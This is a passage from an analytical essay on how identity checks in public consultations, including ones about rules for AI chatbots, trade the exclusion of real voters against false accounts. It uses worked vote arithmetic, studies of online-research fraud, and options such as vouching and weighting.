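The organiser then adds an identity check. In group A, 90% of people pass it, but in group B only 40% do, perhaps because many of its members are migrants. The organiser counts 800 honest votes, each from a different person. Group A casts 720 of them, with 324 in support, and group B casts 80, with 72 in support. Total support is 396 votes, or 49.5%, so the rule fails.

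The identity check caused the rule to lose even though no operator cast false votes. Without the check, an operator would have needed 81 false votes against the rule to defeat it by 541 to 540.

The check wouldn't have changed the percentage if it had excluded the same share of both groups, or if the groups had agreed. The size of the error depends on how many people the check excludes and how different their views are. If *e* is the excluded share of real people, *r* the support among those who remain and *x* the support among those excluded, the check changes the result by

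$$e\,(r - x).$$

Here the check excludes 200 people, 144 of whom support the rule, so the change is 0.20 × (49.5% − 72%), or −4.5 percentage points.

False accounts have a similar formula. If they cast a share *s* of all votes and support the rule at a rate *q*, while real support is *p*, they change the result by

$$s\,(q - p).$$

With 81 false votes out of 1,081, all against, that is 0.075 × (0 − 54%), or about −4 points.

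### When a check improves the result

A check that catches every false account brings the result closer to the truth if the error from excluding real people is smaller in size than the error from false votes. In this example, the check improves accuracy only if the operator casts at least 91 false votes. With 81, it replaces an error of 4 points with one of 4.5. With 91, it makes the percentage slightly more accurate but still produces the wrong winner.

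Real checks also miss some false accounts, and those that remain then compete with fewer real people:

| Situation | Votes counted | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No false votes, no check | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| No false votes, check | 800 | 49.5% |
| 120 false votes against, no check | 1,120 | 48.2% |
| 120 false votes, check stops 90% of them | 812 | 48.8% |
| 120 false votes, check stops half of them | 860 | 46.0% |

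The last row of the table shows the worst result. A check that people running false accounts can often get round, for instance by buying accounts, may exclude as many real people as a strict one and leave the result further from the truth than no check would. A check improves the result only if it removes more distortion from false accounts than it adds by excluding real people.

Meir and colleagues offer a more cautious way to weigh the two errors. Their guarantee for honest voters, described earlier, requires 3σ + 2μ < 1, where σ is the share of false accounts and μ the share of silent real people. Anyone whom a check excludes is silent in this sense. With *S* false accounts, *M* silent people and *H* real people in total, the condition becomes

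$$3S + 2M < H + S, \quad \text{or} \quad S + M < \frac{H}{2}.$$

Excluding one real person weakens the guarantee as much as admitting one false account, so a check that excludes 200 people strengthens the guarantee only if it stops more than 200 false accounts. If the excluded people were a random sample, admitting a false account would weaken the guarantee twice as much as excluding a person, but identity checks rarely exclude people at random.

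This standard is stricter than the previous one because it is based on the worst case for the silent people's views. An organiser who knows something about those views can use the percentages instead.

### What an organiser would have to measure

To apply either test, an organiser needs to estimate how many accounts are false and how many real people the check turns away. To calculate the percentages, the organiser also needs to know the views of both groups. Meir and colleagues note that the share of people who stay silent is usually known exactly, while the share of false accounts has to be estimated by investigating a sample. That works for a town with a list of eligible voters, but the developer of a chatbot open to the whole world has no such list and so can't say how many people stayed away.

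The views of people excluded by an identity check are hard to learn because the check usually removes them before they answer. An organiser could collect votes first and ask for verification afterwards. If, for example, 72% of those who then left had supported a proposed rule, compared with 49.5% of those who passed, counting only verified votes would lower the measured support. But the organiser couldn't tell whether the difference came from real people who refused verification or from fake accounts, since both leave at the same point.

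A cleaner method would be to invite people from a list that an operator can't add to, such as home addresses, and require the check from only a random half of them. Any large difference between the halves would then come from the check. But for an 80% chance of detecting the 4.5-point error in the example, the organiser would need about 2,200 willing participants in each half, more than Collective Constitutional AI recruited altogether.

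### Who drops out of online studies

Health researchers have added checks to many online studies, usually because the studies pay participants and attract fraud. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* rates authenticating personal information as very effective against fraud. It is much less clear how many honest people such checks drive away.

Stemmer, Buck and colleagues (2026), in *Cost and Data Quality Impact of Fraud Mitigation in Online Research*, describe a study of people who experience hallucinations. The team noticed suspicious behaviour, including simultaneous requests from different participants to change their phone numbers, and reviewed all 388 active participants. It asked 164 with risky-looking internet addresses to show a document on a video call. Of those, 149 never replied, 12 missed their appointments, and three confirmed their identity.

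The three make up 1.8% of the 164 flagged participants, which the researchers treat as the minimum share who were real people. The true share could be far higher. Many of the silent participants were probably fraudulent, given the other signs, but someone who hears voices might also have good reason to avoid a video call with a stranger who suspects them of fraud.

*Methods for Authenticating Participants in Fully Web-Based Mobile App Trials* (Guest, Adam and colleagues, 2021) reports a large loss at a much lighter check. The trial recruited boys aged 13 to 18 who were attracted to other boys, and some may not have told their families. Of the 2,544 who consented, only 1,324 gave contact details and entered a code sent to their phones. The other 48% may include duplicates, people who lost interest and boys afraid of being found out, in unknown proportions. Among those who stayed, 35% declined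 an optional request to name their social media accounts.

Other studies mix the causes in the same way. In *Daily level predictors of impaired driving behaviors in young adults*, only 38% of the 5,867 people who filled in a contact form had their identity verified and completed the screening survey. *A Platform for the Remote Conduct of Gene-Environment Interaction Studies* mostly invited people by letter, so there was less reason to suspect fraud. Of 92 visitors who decided not to join, 37% left at the consent page and 11% left at the page asking for personal details. The 11% is only about ten people, and the personal details page didn't ask for an identity document.

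None of these studies required the identity check for only a random half of participants, so they can't tell honest people who refused it from fraudsters. They also don't show how the missing people would have answered.

Enns argues that ID checks also change who stays in the survey pool. People who earn a steady income from surveys have the strongest reason to upload their documents. At one company that requires ID from everyone, 84% of respondents use desktop computers, which Enns takes as a sign of professional survey-takers, though people may find some surveys easier on a large screen. Enns is writing for Verasight, a survey company that competes with firms requiring ID, and he gives no dropout rates.

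### Making the check easier to pass

An organiser can offer several routes to verification. Business Today's *World bank warns against mandatory digital wallets* reports that the World Bank recommends keeping chip-based identity cards, cloud-based wallets and paper credentials alongside phone wallets. Larkin and DiResta point out that people who distrust governments may prefer a private issuer. But offering several routes again makes repeat voting possible, and an attacker will choose the weakest. The organiser can at least publish the result for each route separately, so readers can see whether the outcome depends on the weakest one.

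Alternatives to biometric checks are often missing. According to Biometric Update's *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, 39 of 44 British providers in a government survey used biometrics, and only about half of the 39 offered another way to verify identity.

In-person help can change the result even if it reaches few people. In the example, raising group B's pass rate from 40% to 50% would bring in 20 more people and lift support to 50.5%, enough for the rule to pass. But rural residents have to travel to help desks, and the British government's in-person login option still requires an email address. Help desks also do little for people who refuse to verify their identity because they distrust the organiser.

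Vouching could reach some of those people. If each of the 80 verified members of group B vouched for one other member, 160 of the 200 would take part and support would rise to 53.2%. To stop an operator from building long chains of false accounts, the organiser could let only people with documents vouch, and only once each. An operator could then at most double the number of her accounts that had passed the document check. But the organiser would hold a record of who knows whom, which may frighten undocumented migrants more than a passport check does. Only three of the British providers offered vouching, and none of their certifications covered it.

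Enns recommends asking for ID only when something looks suspicious, such as several respondents using one computer, so that most people never face the check. He cites an independent study, commissioned by the research platform Prolific, that found fewer signs of bots among Verasight's respondents than among Prolific's, although Prolific checks everyone's ID. The study looked for bots, so it doesn't show that Verasight is better at spotting one person with several accounts. People who share a computer at home or in a library are also more likely to attract suspicion, and some of them may also lack documents.

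Muralidharan and colleagues' first recommendation for Indian welfare programmes is safeguards against exclusion, including offline alternatives. For a consultation, an offline alternative might be a paper ballot posted to an invited address.

### Adjusting the count

An organiser can give extra weight to verified members of an under-represented group instead of bringing more people in. If the 80 verified members of group B count as 200 and the 720 from group A count as 800, support returns to exactly 54%.

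This correction works only if the people who pass verification think like those who don't. Members of group B who trust the organiser enough to verify may also trust AI companies more. If only 65% of the 80 supported the rule, weighted support would be 49%, and the rule would fail despite the correction. The organiser also has to know how large each group is and which group each participant belongs to, and asking participants for their group makes them easier to identify.

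Weighting, like quotas on a panel, rewards an operator for claiming to belong to an under-represented group. Each verified member of group B now counts for 2.5 people. If her accounts get past the check, she needs 23 of them in group B to defeat the rule, compared with 91 in group A.

Another option is to count unverified accounts at a reduced weight. Whether this helps depends on whom the check excludes. Suppose first that it excludes 20% of each group. The verified votes favour the rule by 432 to 368, and the unverified real votes favour it by 108 to 92. If unverified votes count in full, 81 false votes are enough to defeat the rule. If each counts as a quarter of a vote, the operator needs 273 false votes.

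With the original pass rates, the same discount makes the rule easier for the operator to defeat. The verified votes go against the rule by 404 to 396, so it needs the votes of its unverified supporters to pass. When those votes count for a quarter of their full weight, the rule still passes, but 57 false votes are now enough to defeat it instead of 81.
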